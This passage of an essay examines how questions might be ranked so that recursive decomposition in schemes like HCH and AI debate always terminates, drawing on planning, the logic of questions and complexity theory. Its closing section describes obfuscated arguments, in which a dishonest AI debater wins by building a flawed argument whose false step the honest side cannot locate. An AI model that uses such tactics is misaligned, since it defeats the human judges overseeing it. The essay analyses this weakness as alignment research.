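This order suits summarising unusually well, because the book already contains everything the answer needs. Many other questions require information from elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might compare two designs for a city's public transport by breaking the comparison down into usefulness, cost and risks. To compare the costs, the person asks what similar projects elsewhere have cost and what interest the city would pay on its debt. Neither answer is in the two designs. The subquestion about similar projects could easily involve more documents than the question it came from, but forbidding it for that reason would be a mistake.

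A question that needs little context can also be hard. A program for the 3x + 1 problem takes only a few lines, but it is hard to tell whether it stops for every starting number. Wu and colleagues could stop dividing the text at short passages because these are easy to summarise, but other questions about a short passage may still be hard to answer.

### Why shorter questions are not smaller

We could ignore the context and order questions by their number of words. This order is well-founded and easy to check, and a question of 20 words can have at most 19 levels of subquestions below it. But helpful subquestions are often longer than their parents.

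A sensible subtask can be longer than the task it comes from, as in an example that Wu and colleagues use to explain decomposition. The task is to write a research report on climate change interventions (8 words). One subtask is to list the most promising interventions (11 words), and one of its own subtasks is to answer how nations could coordinate to avoid tragedies of the commons (14 words). A rule that each subtask must be shorter than the task it comes from would exclude this decomposition.

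A subquestion can be easier than its parent yet take more words to ask, mainly because it has to make sense to whoever receives it. One member of the family driving to the wedding can ask another "how far is it?" and get an answer. A copy who knows nothing about the wedding needs to be told where the journey starts, where the church is, and whether to count the drive home.

If each subquestion had to be shorter than the question it came from, a decomposer would probably start abbreviating. "Is y prime?" is short, but nobody can answer it without knowing what y is, and defining y may take ten pages of algebra. The abbreviation only moves the difficulty into the definition. We could instead count everything the reader needs to understand the question. Then "Is the theorem on page 212 true?" counts as long, because it relies on the previous 211 pages. But it is hard to say where to stop counting,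 since readers also need to know what a theorem is and how to read English.

Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. "Why did Rome fall?" has four words, while a question that asks how often the letter e occurs in an included paragraph may have 300 words, and a child can answer it. If every subquestion had to be shorter than its parent, "Why did Rome fall?" could be a subquestion of the letter-counting question, but could itself only be broken down into questions of three words or fewer. The shortest questions include "Why?" and "Who did it?", so the descent wouldn't end at questions that people can answer directly.

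### Ranking differences in the General Problem Solver

We can order questions by sorting them into kinds and ranking the kinds, instead of measuring each question. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon tried something similar in the General Problem Solver (GPS), an early AI program they first developed in 1957, partly as a model of how people solve problems. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes one version in detail.

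GPS works on three types of goal: transforming one thing into another, reducing a difference between two things, and applying an operator (an action or a rule). To transform A into B, GPS compares them, picks a difference, and looks in a table for an operator that affects differences of that kind. If the operator can't yet be applied to A, GPS sets a new goal of reducing the difference between A and what the operator requires.

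In Newell's worked example, GPS has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two formulas differ in the order of their parts and in the words that connect them. GPS can remove these differences in three steps, by swapping the two halves, replacing "if not P then Q" with the equivalent "P or Q", and swapping P and Q.

A program like this could create new goals forever, so whoever set it up for a subject also had to rank the kinds of difference by difficulty. GPS used the ranking to favour subgoals easier than the goals they served. Suppose you need to get to the airport. A taxi would reduce the distance, but you need to book it, and your phone is flat, so you need to charge it. If distance ranks above booking and booking above charging, every subgoal is smaller than its goal, and three kinds of difference allow at most three levels.

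If your charger is at a friend's house, you have to travel there to charge your phone, so the charging problem now contains a distance problem. A strict ranking that places charging problems below distance problems doesn't allow this. That restriction might prevent a circular breakdown, or it might exclude your only way of getting to the airport.

Ernst (1969), in *Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS*, used a formal model to find when GPS is bound to succeed. The key condition is that the differences can be ordered so that each has an operator that removes it without disturbing any harder difference. GPS can then start with the hardest difference and work down the list without returning to any it has already removed. This condition fails for Rubik's cube if the operators are single turns of a face and the differences are pieces in the wrong place, because towards the end almost any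 turn that would help one piece moves others that were already right.

Each subject also needs its own ranking. Newell's version had two complete subjects, symbolic logic and a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river. The general part of the program took up 4,700 words of memory, and logic needed another 2,100. GPS was designed on the assumption that problems come in large classes, and that the same facts and rules of thumb apply throughout a class. This is reasonable for formulas in logic, but a single question about a city's transport may involve engineering, debt and the habits of commuters.

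### Levels for tasks

Later planning programs worked more like a decomposer. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, someone writes down a finite list of task types and some methods for breaking them down. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives the example of travelling to New York. One method is to fly, which involves making a reservation, getting to the airport, buying a ticket and boarding the plane. Others are to drive or take the train. The planner keeps replacing tasks with smaller ones until only actions it can carry out directly are left, then tries to put them in an order that works.

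In HTN planning, all the methods are known in advance, unlike the ways of breaking down a question in ordinary language. Even so, Erol and colleagues proved that no program can always tell whether a given HTN problem has a plan. Their proof treats grammar rules as methods. A rule that makes a sentence out of a noun phrase and a verb phrase is a method for the task "sentence", and words are the basic actions. Given two such grammars, we can set up a problem that has a plan exactly when some string of words is a sentence in both. No general procedure can decide whether two grammars of this kind share a sentence, so none can decide whether a plan exists.

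The problem becomes decidable if the methods are acyclic, meaning that no task can come up again while the planner is breaking it down. Each task then has a level. *HTN Problem Spaces* (Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2013) gives basic actions level 0 and puts every other task one level above the highest task in any of its methods. These levels are ranks in a well-founded order, but they belong to types of task instead of individual tasks. You can therefore check the methods once, before anyone makes a request, and know that every decomposition will end.

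Alford and colleagues also found exactly how far the rule can be relaxed if the planner keeps a record of what it has already tried. A method that replaces a task with a single other task may stay on the same level, but a method that produces two or more tasks must put all of them on lower levels. If such levels exist, only finitely many lists of tasks can arise. Otherwise, breaking down some task can eventually produce that same task again along with at least one other, and the lists can grow without limit. A computer can quickly check which is the case from the methods alone.

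A decomposer could therefore be allowed to rephrase questions. The questions about Ana's age and her year of birth each led only to the other, so both can share a level, and a record of earlier questions is enough to stop the team passing them back and forth. The team would still need another way to find the answer. A record didn't stop the child who kept asking why, because every question was new, but it works here because the list of task types is fixed and the lists of tasks can't keep growing.

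Another exception allows a task to lead back to its own level in its last step, as in "tidy one room, then tidy the rest of the house". If the planner carries out the earlier steps before it breaks down the last one, the list of unfinished tasks stays short. The possibilities are then finite again, and a check for repeats ends the search.

*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* instead keeps the cyclic methods and proves that the problem becomes decidable if the planner may also add actions that no method calls for. Roughly, whenever a task leads back to itself, the planner can skip the loop and insert any actions that the loop would have supplied.

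A decidable problem may still take too long to solve in practice. Zhang and Bercher, in *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks*, study a seemingly very simple case, in which a single task either disappears or turns into a fixed group of actions and another copy of itself. If those actions can come in any order relative to the copy, the time needed to decide whether a plan exists can grow as fast as the Ackermann function, which gives a number with 19,729 digits for inputs of just 4 and 2. If the copy must come last, the problem is no harder than ordinary planning, which is still difficult but which programs can often do.

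### What it would take to rank kinds of question

Doing the same for questions in ordinary language would require a list of kinds of question and the kinds of subquestion each may be broken into. It would also require a reliable way to tell what kind a new question is, and people or models that can answer the lowest kind directly.

Suppose we give each question a level according to its type: 3 for what to do, 2 for what will happen, 1 for why something happened, and 0 for anything you can look up. A city council wants to know whether to close the centre to cars. It asks what would happen to the shops, then why trade went up in a town that did this, then how much the shops there sold in the year before the closure and the year after. The levels go 3, 2, 1, 0, and the decomposition looks sensible.

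But four levels allow at most three steps down, and hard questions tend to lead to subquestions of the same kind. For example, what will happen to the shops depends on how many people will take the bus, and both are forecasts. We could order questions of the same kind by a second number, such as the amount of text to read. This would also help with the transport example, because a subquestion of a lower kind could use any number of new documents. The forecast about buses would still have to involve less text than the forecast about shops, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

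Questions can also lead to subquestions of a supposedly higher kind. In the transport example, comparing costs looks factual, but one design may be cheap to build and expensive to maintain. Christiano and colleagues therefore include a subquestion about how to weigh costs now against costs later, and below it another about how much we care about the future for its own sake, which is closer to a question about what to do. We could move cost comparisons to a higher level, but a great many factual questions depend on a judgement about what matters, and we would have to move those up too. If two kinds of question can each have the other as one of several subquestions, the rule that Alford and colleagues found rules out any assignment of levels.

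The person writing the list could forbid the awkward cases. Erol and colleagues give the example of a traveller who has no driving licence. Learning to drive would be one way to get to New York, but the user can tell the planner that driving is an option only for people who already have a licence. The user knows enough about travel to be confident that this rules out nothing important. Someone who bans all questions about values from comparisons of cost can't be as confident, because the comparison may depend on the answers to those questions.

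Sorting the questions is also difficult, because their wording often doesn't show what kind they are. "How many people died in the famine?" sounds like something you can look up, and you can if someone made a careful count at the time. Otherwise, a historian may have to compare parish registers, estimate how many people left the area, and decide whether to include deaths from disease. You may have to start answering the question to find out which kind it is.

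## Ordering questions by what their answers settle

We can also compare two questions by their possible answers. Anyone who knows exactly who came to a party knows whether Ann came, but someone who knows only whether Ann came may know nothing about the other guests. In this sense "Did Ann come?" is smaller than "Who came?", and we can tell this without knowing who came. Linguists and logicians have defined this relation precisely, and some call the smaller question a "subquestion" of the larger one.

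### Questions as partitions

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that a question sets up a choice between the propositions that count as answers to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* article points out that this leaves open which propositions count as answers. If someone asks who is coming to dinner, you might reply "Paul", "only Paul and Nina" or "some girls from my class". In 1984, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof avoided the problem by using only complete answers, which leave out nothing that the question asks for. Exactly one complete answer is true in each possible situation, so a question sorts the situations into groups, one for each complete answer. Mathematicians call this a partition and the groups its cells.

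If Ann, Ben and Cal were invited to a party, there are eight possible situations, because each of them either came or didn't. The table names each situation by the initials of those who came, with 0 for nobody.

| Question | Cells | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which of Ann, Ben and Cal came? | ABC; AB; AC; BC; A; B; C; 0 | 8 |
| Which of Ann and Ben came? | ABC, AB; AC, A; BC, B; C, 0 | 4 |
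| How many of them came? | ABC; AB, AC, BC; A, B, C; 0 | 4 |
| Did Ann come? | ABC, AB, AC, A; BC, B, C, 0 | 2 |
| Did Cal come? | ABC, AC, BC, C; AB, A, B, 0 | 2 |

One question entails another if every complete answer to the first also answers the second. In the table, each cell of the first question then lies inside a cell of the second. The question at the top entails all the others. "Which of Ann and Ben came?" entails "Did Ann come?", but it doesn't entail "How many of them came?", because Cal may or may not have come. We can call one question smaller than another if the other entails it but it doesn't entail the other.

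Craige Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, uses entailment between questions to explain what makes conversations coherent. Roberts treats a conversation as a shared inquiry into one question, "What is the way things are?" Nobody can answer that directly, so people adopt a strategy of easier questions, each of which may have its own strategy. Roberts calls the entailed question a subquestion and the one that entails it a superquestion. If Hilary and Robin are the only people and bagels and tofu the only foods, then "Who ate what?" splits into "What did Hilary eat?" and "What did Robin eat?", and each of these splits into a question about bagels and a question about tofu. The speakers keep the open questions on a stack, with the newest on top, and remove each one once they have answered it, just as many computer programs keep track of recursive calls.

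### When the descent ends

A similar strategy works for the party question. A decomposer can split "Which of Ann, Ben and Cal came?" into "Which of Ann and Ben came?" and "Did Cal come?", then split the first into "Did Ann come?" and "Did Ben come?". The number of complete answers falls from 8 to 4 to 2. To combine the subanswers, the decomposer keeps only the situations that fit all of them. If Ann came, Ben didn't and Cal did, only AC is left.

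Any descent like this must end if the original question has finitely many complete answers. Suppose Q entails a smaller question R. Every cell of R is then made up of whole cells of Q. If each contained only one, the two partitions would be identical and R would not be smaller. So at least one cell of R contains two or more cells of Q, and R has fewer cells than Q. The number of complete answers is therefore a whole-number rank that falls at each step.

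A question with n complete answers can have at most n − 2 levels of subquestions before the descent reaches yes-or-no questions. Only a question with a single possible answer is smaller than a yes-or-no question, and there is no need to ask it. If the question is which of 30 guests came to a party, n is over a billion, but halving the guest list each time reaches single guests after five rounds.

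The answers to some questions don't form a partition. For example, the natural answers to "If Ann comes, will Ben come too?" are "if she comes, he will" and "if she comes, he won't". In standard logic both are true when Ann stays at home, so the answers overlap. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question meaning = resolution conditions*, defends a newer approach that defines a question by the information that would resolve it. One question then entails another if whatever resolves the first also resolves the second. If there are finitely many possible situations, there are only finitely many different questions, so the descent still ends.

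A question with infinitely many possible answers allows an endless descent. If we start with "Which natural number is it?" and merge the answers 0 and 1, we get "Is it at most 1, and if not, which number is it?" We can then merge 2 with these, then 3, and so on. Each question is smaller than the one before, and infinitely many answers always remain to be merged.

A decomposer could even follow this descent while asking only useful questions. "Is it at most 1, and if not, which number is it?" splits into "Is it 2?" and "Is it at most 2, and if not, which number is it?" The two subanswers together settle the parent, but the second subquestion can be split in the same way, and so on forever. We can prevent this by limiting the possible answers to a finite set in advance, for example by asking for a weight of at most 10 kilograms, to the nearest gram.

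### Salt and sugar

Roberts's examples about bagels and tofu fit this order perfectly, but they are unusual. Christiano illustrated amplification with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The assistant can't answer this, so the person first asks how to measure solubility, and learns that it is measured by how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre. The answers are 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

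"How much of each dissolves?" is a larger question than "Which dissolves better?" because any complete answer to the first settles the second, but not the reverse. If we round each amount to one of four levels, the first has 16 complete answers and the second has three (salt, sugar or a tie). A question about only one of the amounts has four answers, but it is neither larger nor smaller than the comparison, since neither settles the other. The order therefore rules out both single-amount questions as subquestions of the comparison, even though their answers together settle it.

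We can say exactly what it does allow. Hamami (2010), in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry meets Dynamic Epistemic Logics*, considers decompositions in which the subanswers together settle the parent and the parent entails each subquestion. In such a decomposition, anyone who knew the parent's answer would also know all the subanswers, so the subanswers together contain exactly the same information as the parent's answer. The decomposer can't use any fact that the final answer leaves out. This is fine for a guest list, but it rules out most uses of evidence, because a conclusion rarely contains all the evidence for it. (Hamami's definition also lets a question be its own subquestion, so it would need to require strictly smaller subquestions to prevent loops.)

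Under this order, the family planning its drive to the wedding could not break down "Is driving cheaper than the train?", because a yes-or-no question is already as small as a question worth asking can be. The price of petrol helps to answer it, but knowing that driving is cheaper doesn't tell you the price of petrol, so asking for that price doesn't count as a smaller question.

Roberts noticed a similar problem in conversation. Someone who wonders what kinds of seafood John will eat might ask whether he is allergic to clams. The first question doesn't entail the second, because John might avoid clams for some other reason, such as keeping kosher. So Roberts doesn't require each question on the stack to entail the ones above it. Under the formal rule, a complete answer to the newer question must at least partly answer the older one, given what the speakers already know. This fits real conversations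 better, but it doesn't ensure that each new question is smaller than the last. A complete answer to any question answers that same question, so the rule would let Hugh pass his question on unchanged.

### Judging subquestions by whether they help

Perhaps we should drop the demand that the parent settle the subquestion, and look only at whether the subquestion helps. The logician Andrzej Wiśniewski (2012), in *Varieties of Erotetic Implication*, describes a relation of this kind. ("Erotetic" means "to do with questions".) One question implies another, given some background facts, if two conditions hold:

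1. If the first question has a true answer and the background facts are true, the second question has a true answer too.
2. Every possible answer to the second question, together with the background facts, narrows down the possible answers to the first.

In one of Wiśniewski's examples, Andrew has left for Paris, London or Moscow. If he left in the morning, he went to Paris or London, and if he left in the evening, he went to Moscow. The question of where he went therefore implies the question of when he left. The answer "in the morning" narrows the possible cities to two, and "in the evening" narrows them to one.

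This relation can justify the questions about salt and sugar, but only through an intermediate question. "Which dissolves better?" doesn't directly imply "How much salt dissolves?", because if the answer is one of the middle levels, sugar could still dissolve better, worse or equally well. But "Which dissolves better?" implies "How much of each dissolves?", since any pair of amounts settles the comparison. That question implies "How much salt dissolves?", since any answer reduces the 16 combinations to 4. The number of possible answers therefore rises from 3 to 16 before falling to 4.

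Erotetic implication also doesn't prevent loops. In another of Wiśniewski's examples, Andrew lies if and only if he speaks very slowly. "Is Andrew lying?" and "Does Andrew speak very slowly?" then imply each other, so two decomposers could pass them back and forth forever, as with the questions about Ana's age and her year of birth.

The relation is also too strict in requiring every possible answer to help. The question about John's allergy fails this test, since "no, he isn't allergic" leaves open whether he will eat clams. Wiśniewski considers requiring only that at least one answer help, but rejects that version as too general to capture which steps from one question to another are valid. But a question that might settle the matter can still be worth asking when someone is choosing what to investigate.

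Leśniewski and Wiśniewski (2001), in *Reducibility of Questions to Sets of Questions*, add the condition that no subquestion has more possible answers than its parent. Under their definition, a question reduces to a set of subquestions if it meets this condition, any combination of answers to the subquestions yields an answer to the parent, and the parent has a true answer exactly when all the subquestions do. For example, "Who is John: a teacher, a scholar, or a clerk?" reduces to three yes-or-no questions, one for each job, provided that "none of these" counts as an answer. If we already know that he is one of the three, any two of those questions are enough.

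The condition on size excludes the questions about salt and sugar, because there are four levels and only three results. It also doesn't guarantee that the descent ends, because it allows a subquestion to have as many answers as its parent, so a question could reduce to itself.

If each subquestion had to have strictly fewer answers than the question it came from, every descent would end, even from "Which natural number is it?", whose subquestions would each have finitely many answers. But finitely many such subquestions have only finitely many combinations of answers, too few to distinguish infinitely many numbers. The stricter rule would also leave yes-or-no questions with no subquestions.

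The original rule allows more reductions of yes-or-no questions. "Is John both a teacher and a scholar?" reduces to "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John a scholar?", although all three have two answers. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski cite a proof that, in a formal language, any yes-or-no question without words like "all" and "some" reduces to finitely many questions about basic statements. This descent ends because the formulas get shorter as the decomposer removes each "and", "or" and "not". This orders questions by length, so the smallest ones may still be hard to answer.

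### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Counting a question's complete answers ignores how likely each one is. Entropy, a measure from Claude Shannon's information theory, takes these probabilities into account. If the complete answers have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the question's entropy is the sum of p<sub>i</sub> × log<sub>2</sub>(1/p<sub>i</sub>), measured in bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question whose answer you already know has an entropy of 0.

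Knuth, in *Measuring Questions*, arranges questions in a lattice, an ordered structure in which any two items have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The order depends on whether answering one question also answers another, and entropy measures how much information each question asks for. In an example from *Alice in Wonderland*, either Alice stole the tarts, the Knave of Hearts did, or nobody did. Knuth calls "Precisely who stole the tarts?" the central issue because its answer settles every other question about the theft.

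Suppose the three possibilities have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The central issue then has an entropy of 1.36 bits. "Did anyone steal the tarts?" merges the first two answers and has 1 bit, while "Did Alice steal the tarts?" has only 0.47. Merging answers that have some chance of being true always lowers the entropy, so entropy agrees with entailment, and it can also rank two yes-or-no questions. (Knuth uses the same three probabilities to argue that the merged question is the more relevant one, but the formula in the paper gives the opposite result.)

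Entropy still ranks the salt and sugar questions the wrong way round. If the four levels are equally likely for each substance and the two amounts are independent, the comparison has 1.56 bits of entropy, each amount has 2, and the two amounts together have 4. A rule that entropy must fall at each step would also need a minimum drop.

A more promising idea is to measure how much uncertainty remains about the original question. Hamami describes Robert van Rooij's proposal to value a question by how much its answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the original question. By this measure, asking about salt is worthwhile because it reduces the uncertainty about the comparison from 1.56 bits to an average of 1.16. If salt dissolves at the lowest or highest level, 0.81 bits remain, and at either middle level 1.5 bits remain. Asking about sugar then reduces the uncertainty to 0.

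But that reduction is only an average, and a particular answer can increase the uncertainty. Suppose the family is 90 per cent sure that driving is cheaper, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. They then learn there is a one-in-five chance that a toll on the route has doubled. If it has, the odds that driving is cheaper are even, and if it hasn't, driving is certainly cheaper. Asking about the toll should leave 0.2 bits on average, but if the toll has doubled, the family's uncertainty rises to 1 bit. Even then, they have made progress, because they were too confident before.

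The first question in Christiano's example also scores zero on this measure. Learning how to measure solubility doesn't change how likely salt is to be more soluble than sugar, so it removes no uncertainty about the comparison. It helped because the person then knew what to ask next.

Even if every answer reduced the uncertainty about the main question, the recursion might not end. The copy who receives "How much salt dissolves?" starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about that question, more than the person above had about the comparison. If this copy asks for help, the next copy may start with even more. The remaining uncertainty can measure one decomposer's progress through a series of questions, but it need not decrease from one level of the tree to the next.

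### Informative questions and easy ones

All these measures concern what an answer tells you, not how hard the answer is to find. If a friend writes a random ten-digit number on a card, "What number is on the card?" has an entropy of about 33 bits, but you can answer it in a few seconds by looking. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the 3x + 1 process always reaches 1 has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, but removing it would take a proof.

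The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose model of inquiry Hamami develops, recognised that the same question can be "big" in one inquiry and "small" in another. A theorist may treat the result of an experiment as the answer to one small question. For the experimenter who has to produce that result, the same question is a big one that takes many instrument readings to answer. They would agree about which questions entail which, but only the theorist can treat this question as primitive.

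This order is no use for mathematical questions. The product of 351 and 5019 is the same in every possible situation, so "What is 351 × 5019?" has a single cell and an entropy of 0. That puts it at the bottom of the order, along with 300 × 5019 and every other mathematical question that has a definite answer, however hard. Ought's way of breaking down this multiplication therefore doesn't move down the order. We could give the question some entropy by assigning probabilities to several possible products, as someone who hasn't done the calculation might. But those probabilities would change as the person worked, so the size of the question would depend on how much of the calculation they had done.

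## Ordering questions by the computation they need

Multiplying 351 by 5019 takes work, even though the answer is the same in every possible situation. Computational complexity theorists measure that work in steps and memory. They group questions into problems, such as "what is a × b?", and study how fast the steps and memory needed grow as the questions get longer. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the question's length n. Theorists treat such programs as efficient, since exponential numbers of steps soon become impractical. At n = 100, n<sup>3</sup> is a million and 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

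### Problems that reduce to smaller versions of themselves

A problem is downward self-reducible if a polynomial-time program can answer any question in it given the answers to strictly smaller questions from the same problem. *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (Gajulapalli, Ghentiyala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

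Suppose a host has three conditions for a dinner. Ann or Ben must come, Ann will come only if Cal does, and Ben and Cal can't both come. To find out whether any guest list works, a decomposer can first fix whether Ann comes. If she does, the conditions shrink to "Cal comes, and Ben and Cal don't both come". If she doesn't, they shrink to "Ben comes, and Ben and Cal don't both come". Each subquestion is a shorter formula about two people. Fixing Ben and then Cal leaves formulas that are either true or false. The combining step answers yes if either subanswer is yes. Both subanswers are yes here, because the host can invite Ann and Cal, or Ben alone.

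With n variables, the tree is at most n levels deep, but it can have 2<sup>n</sup> leaves. Thirty guests can give over a billion leaves, and 300 can give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Complexity theorists also use more general orders than length. *Unambiguous Computation* gives two conditions, for some polynomials p and q:

1. Any descent from a question of length n takes fewer than p(n) steps.
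2. No question smaller than a question of length n is longer than q(n).

*Unambiguous Computation* traces the definition of these orders to a 1979 paper, though some authors credit the computer scientist Ker-I Ko, who used them in the early 1980s.

Under these conditions, a subquestion can be longer than its parent. For example, each letter added to a partly filled crossword makes the question "Can anyone complete this crossword?" longer to write down, but leaves fewer squares to fill. *Unambiguous Computation* uses an order in which extending a string, up to a maximum length, makes it smaller. Gajulapalli and colleagues allow any suitably bounded measure that falls at each recursive call, because they think this describes recursive algorithms better than length does.

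If a problem has such an order, and a polynomial-time decomposer whose subquestions respect it, a program can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, which puts it in the class PSPACE. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (2022) describes the result for downward self-reducible problems as folklore, and the proof is short. The program explores one branch of the tree at a time. When it finishes a subquestion, it keeps the answer, erases the working and reuses the space. The program never has more than p(n) unfinished questions, by the first condition, and none is longer than q(n), by the second, so the working for each also takes polynomial memory. With 30 guests, the program holds at most 31 formulas at once, although it may go through over a billion.

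This proof fails without the first condition. *P-Immune Sets with Holes Lack Self-Reducibility Properties* also considers "word-decreasing" self-reductions, where a subquestion may be as long as its parent if it comes earlier in dictionary order. There are 2<sup>100</sup> strings of 100 bits, so a descent through them could leave the program with about 10<sup>30</sup> unfinished questions.

Some precisely defined problems may have no helpful decomposition that follows the obvious order. In factoring, where the obvious order is by length, the factors of shorter numbers would have to help you factor a longer one. Gajulapalli and colleagues note that a way to do this would settle long-standing questions about how hard factoring is.

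### What debate and HCH can reach

Satisfiability has an unusually simple combining step, because a single yes at the bottom of the tree makes the whole answer yes. The host can therefore prove that some guest list works by showing it. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) notes that every problem with this kind of self-reduction is in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. But to show that no guest list works, a decomposer may have to cover the whole tree.

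*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who only has to settle the point they end up disagreeing about. One of its examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. She has to split her total, so she says there are 4 below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the 3. Alice splits it into 2 from 8 to 11 and 1 from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the 2. Two rounds later, Alice is claiming that 9 is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't. This took four rounds for 16 numbers, and 100 rounds would be enough for 2<sup>100</sup> numbers.

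Irving and colleagues show that debates like this can settle every problem in PSPACE if the judge runs in polynomial time, the number of turns is polynomial and both debaters play perfectly. With a fixed number of turns, debate can settle only problems in the lower levels of a hierarchy that starts with NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of queries the judge needs to make to the transcript grows only with the logarithm of n.

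Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, asked the same question about HCH. Hubinger assumes that the human, H, is a polynomial-time program and that the model, M, always gives exactly the answer H would give with M's help. In "weak" HCH, H and M exchange ordinary text that must be short enough for H to read. In the first proof, H simulates another program. Each question describes that program's entire memory, and H works out one step and asks M how the run ends from there. The questions stay short enough if the program uses polynomial memory, so weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE.

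The follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, avoids copying the memory by having H ask what one small part of it contained at step i. H works this out from a few answers about step i − 1. Writing the step number 10<sup>30</sup> takes only 31 digits, so the questions stay short even when the run is very long. Weak HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time. Strong HCH also allows messages to contain pointers to texts of any length, and H reads only the relevant part of each text. Strong HCH can solve every problem in R, the class of problems that some program always solves in finite time.

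| Method | Problems it can solve | Length of messages | Depth | What has to be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive program with one of Ko's orders | Some of those in PSPACE | Polynomial | Polynomial | Nothing beyond a correct program |
| Debate | PSPACE | Polynomial | Polynomial | Both debaters' play |
| Weak HCH | At least EXP | Polynomial | Exponential | M's imitation of H |
| Strong HCH | At least R | Unlimited, through pointers | Any finite depth | M's imitation of H |

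The step number in the EXP proof would be an excellent rank if depth didn't matter. Anyone can read it off the question, it falls by one with each subquestion, and at step 0 the answer is obvious. But a system that descended a billion levels a second would take about 30 trillion years to get from step 10<sup>30</sup> to step 0. Hubinger's M avoids the descent only because the proof assumes that training has already made M perfect.

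Irving and colleagues call their own results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. One commenter on Hubinger's post went further, arguing that if the safety case for a method assumes perfect play, and no physical machine can play perfectly, it doesn't cover any machine we can build.

### Why a complexity class cannot rank one question

Another commenter pointed out that people can settle a satisfiability question with fewer than ten clauses but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication takes only polynomial time and no polynomial-time method is known for satisfiability in general. Complexity classes describe how the computation needed grows across an infinite family of questions, so they don't determine which of two particular questions is harder.

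By this standard, no single question is hard, because complexity theory requires only that a fast program exists, even if we don't know which program it is. For example, "Does the 3x + 1 process always reach 1?" has a fixed answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is right, and both finish immediately. The same is true of any finite list of questions, even a list of every question anyone will ever ask, because a program can contain a table of all the answers.

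Computer scientists have tried to define difficulty for single questions. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* cites an early paper on this, *What is a hard instance of a computational problem?* This work led to instance complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that answers the question within a time limit and never gives a wrong answer to any other question in the same problem, though it may reply "don't know". A program that always prints "yes" might get the one question right by luck, but it doesn't qualify because it would be wrong on others.

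By this measure, the question of whether a 200-digit number is even is easy, because a few lines of code answer every question of that kind. A question is hard if no program is much shorter than one that recognises this exact question and has the answer written in. But that program is never much longer than the question, so no short question has high instance complexity. "Why did Rome fall?" would count as easy, just as it did when we counted words. We would also have to say which problem it belongs to and what the right answers to all the other questions in that problem are.

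Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, counts a program's running time as well as its length. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents it as a form of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Kt(x) is the lowest value of |p| + log<sub>2</sub>t among programs that print the string x, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. We can apply this to a question by taking the Kt of its answer and giving the program the question as input, without counting the question in |p|.

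Suppose the question asks for a factor of a 200-digit number that is the product of two 100-digit primes. A program that contains one of the primes needs about 332 bits for it. A short program that tries every possible factor takes roughly 10<sup>100</sup> steps, and log<sub>2</sub> of that is also about 332. A one-bit hint that halves the search leaves Kt unchanged. A better factoring method would lower Kt, as it should. But a yes-or-no answer always has a tiny Kt, because a short program can print "yes" or "no" at once, so the measure again fails on the 3x + 1 question.

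Both measures also depend on the programming language. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* explains that changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it may be thousands of bits, which could reverse the order of a subquestion and its parent if the subquestion scores only 20 bits less. We could fix one language, but the choice would be arbitrary.

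The scores are also very hard to compute. No program can compute ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, and *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that only finitely many strings can be proved incompressible. A program can compute Kt by trying other programs with time limits, but the search takes exponential time. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) uses an earlier result that a program that could look up Kt values instantly and check guesses in polynomial time could verify the answer to any problem in EXP. Even instant lookup would not help a supervisor approve a subquestion, because the supervisor would need the answer before looking up its Kt.

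### Arguments whose false step nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of Alice's claim was false. To know this for numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup>, he might have to count the primes himself. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that this is a serious weakness of debate. A dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither knows where.

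Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. She splits the numbers that could be its smaller factor into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. So he guesses a range, Alice splits it in half, and they continue. After about 1,000 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it divides RSA-2048. It almost certainly doesn't, so Alice wins.

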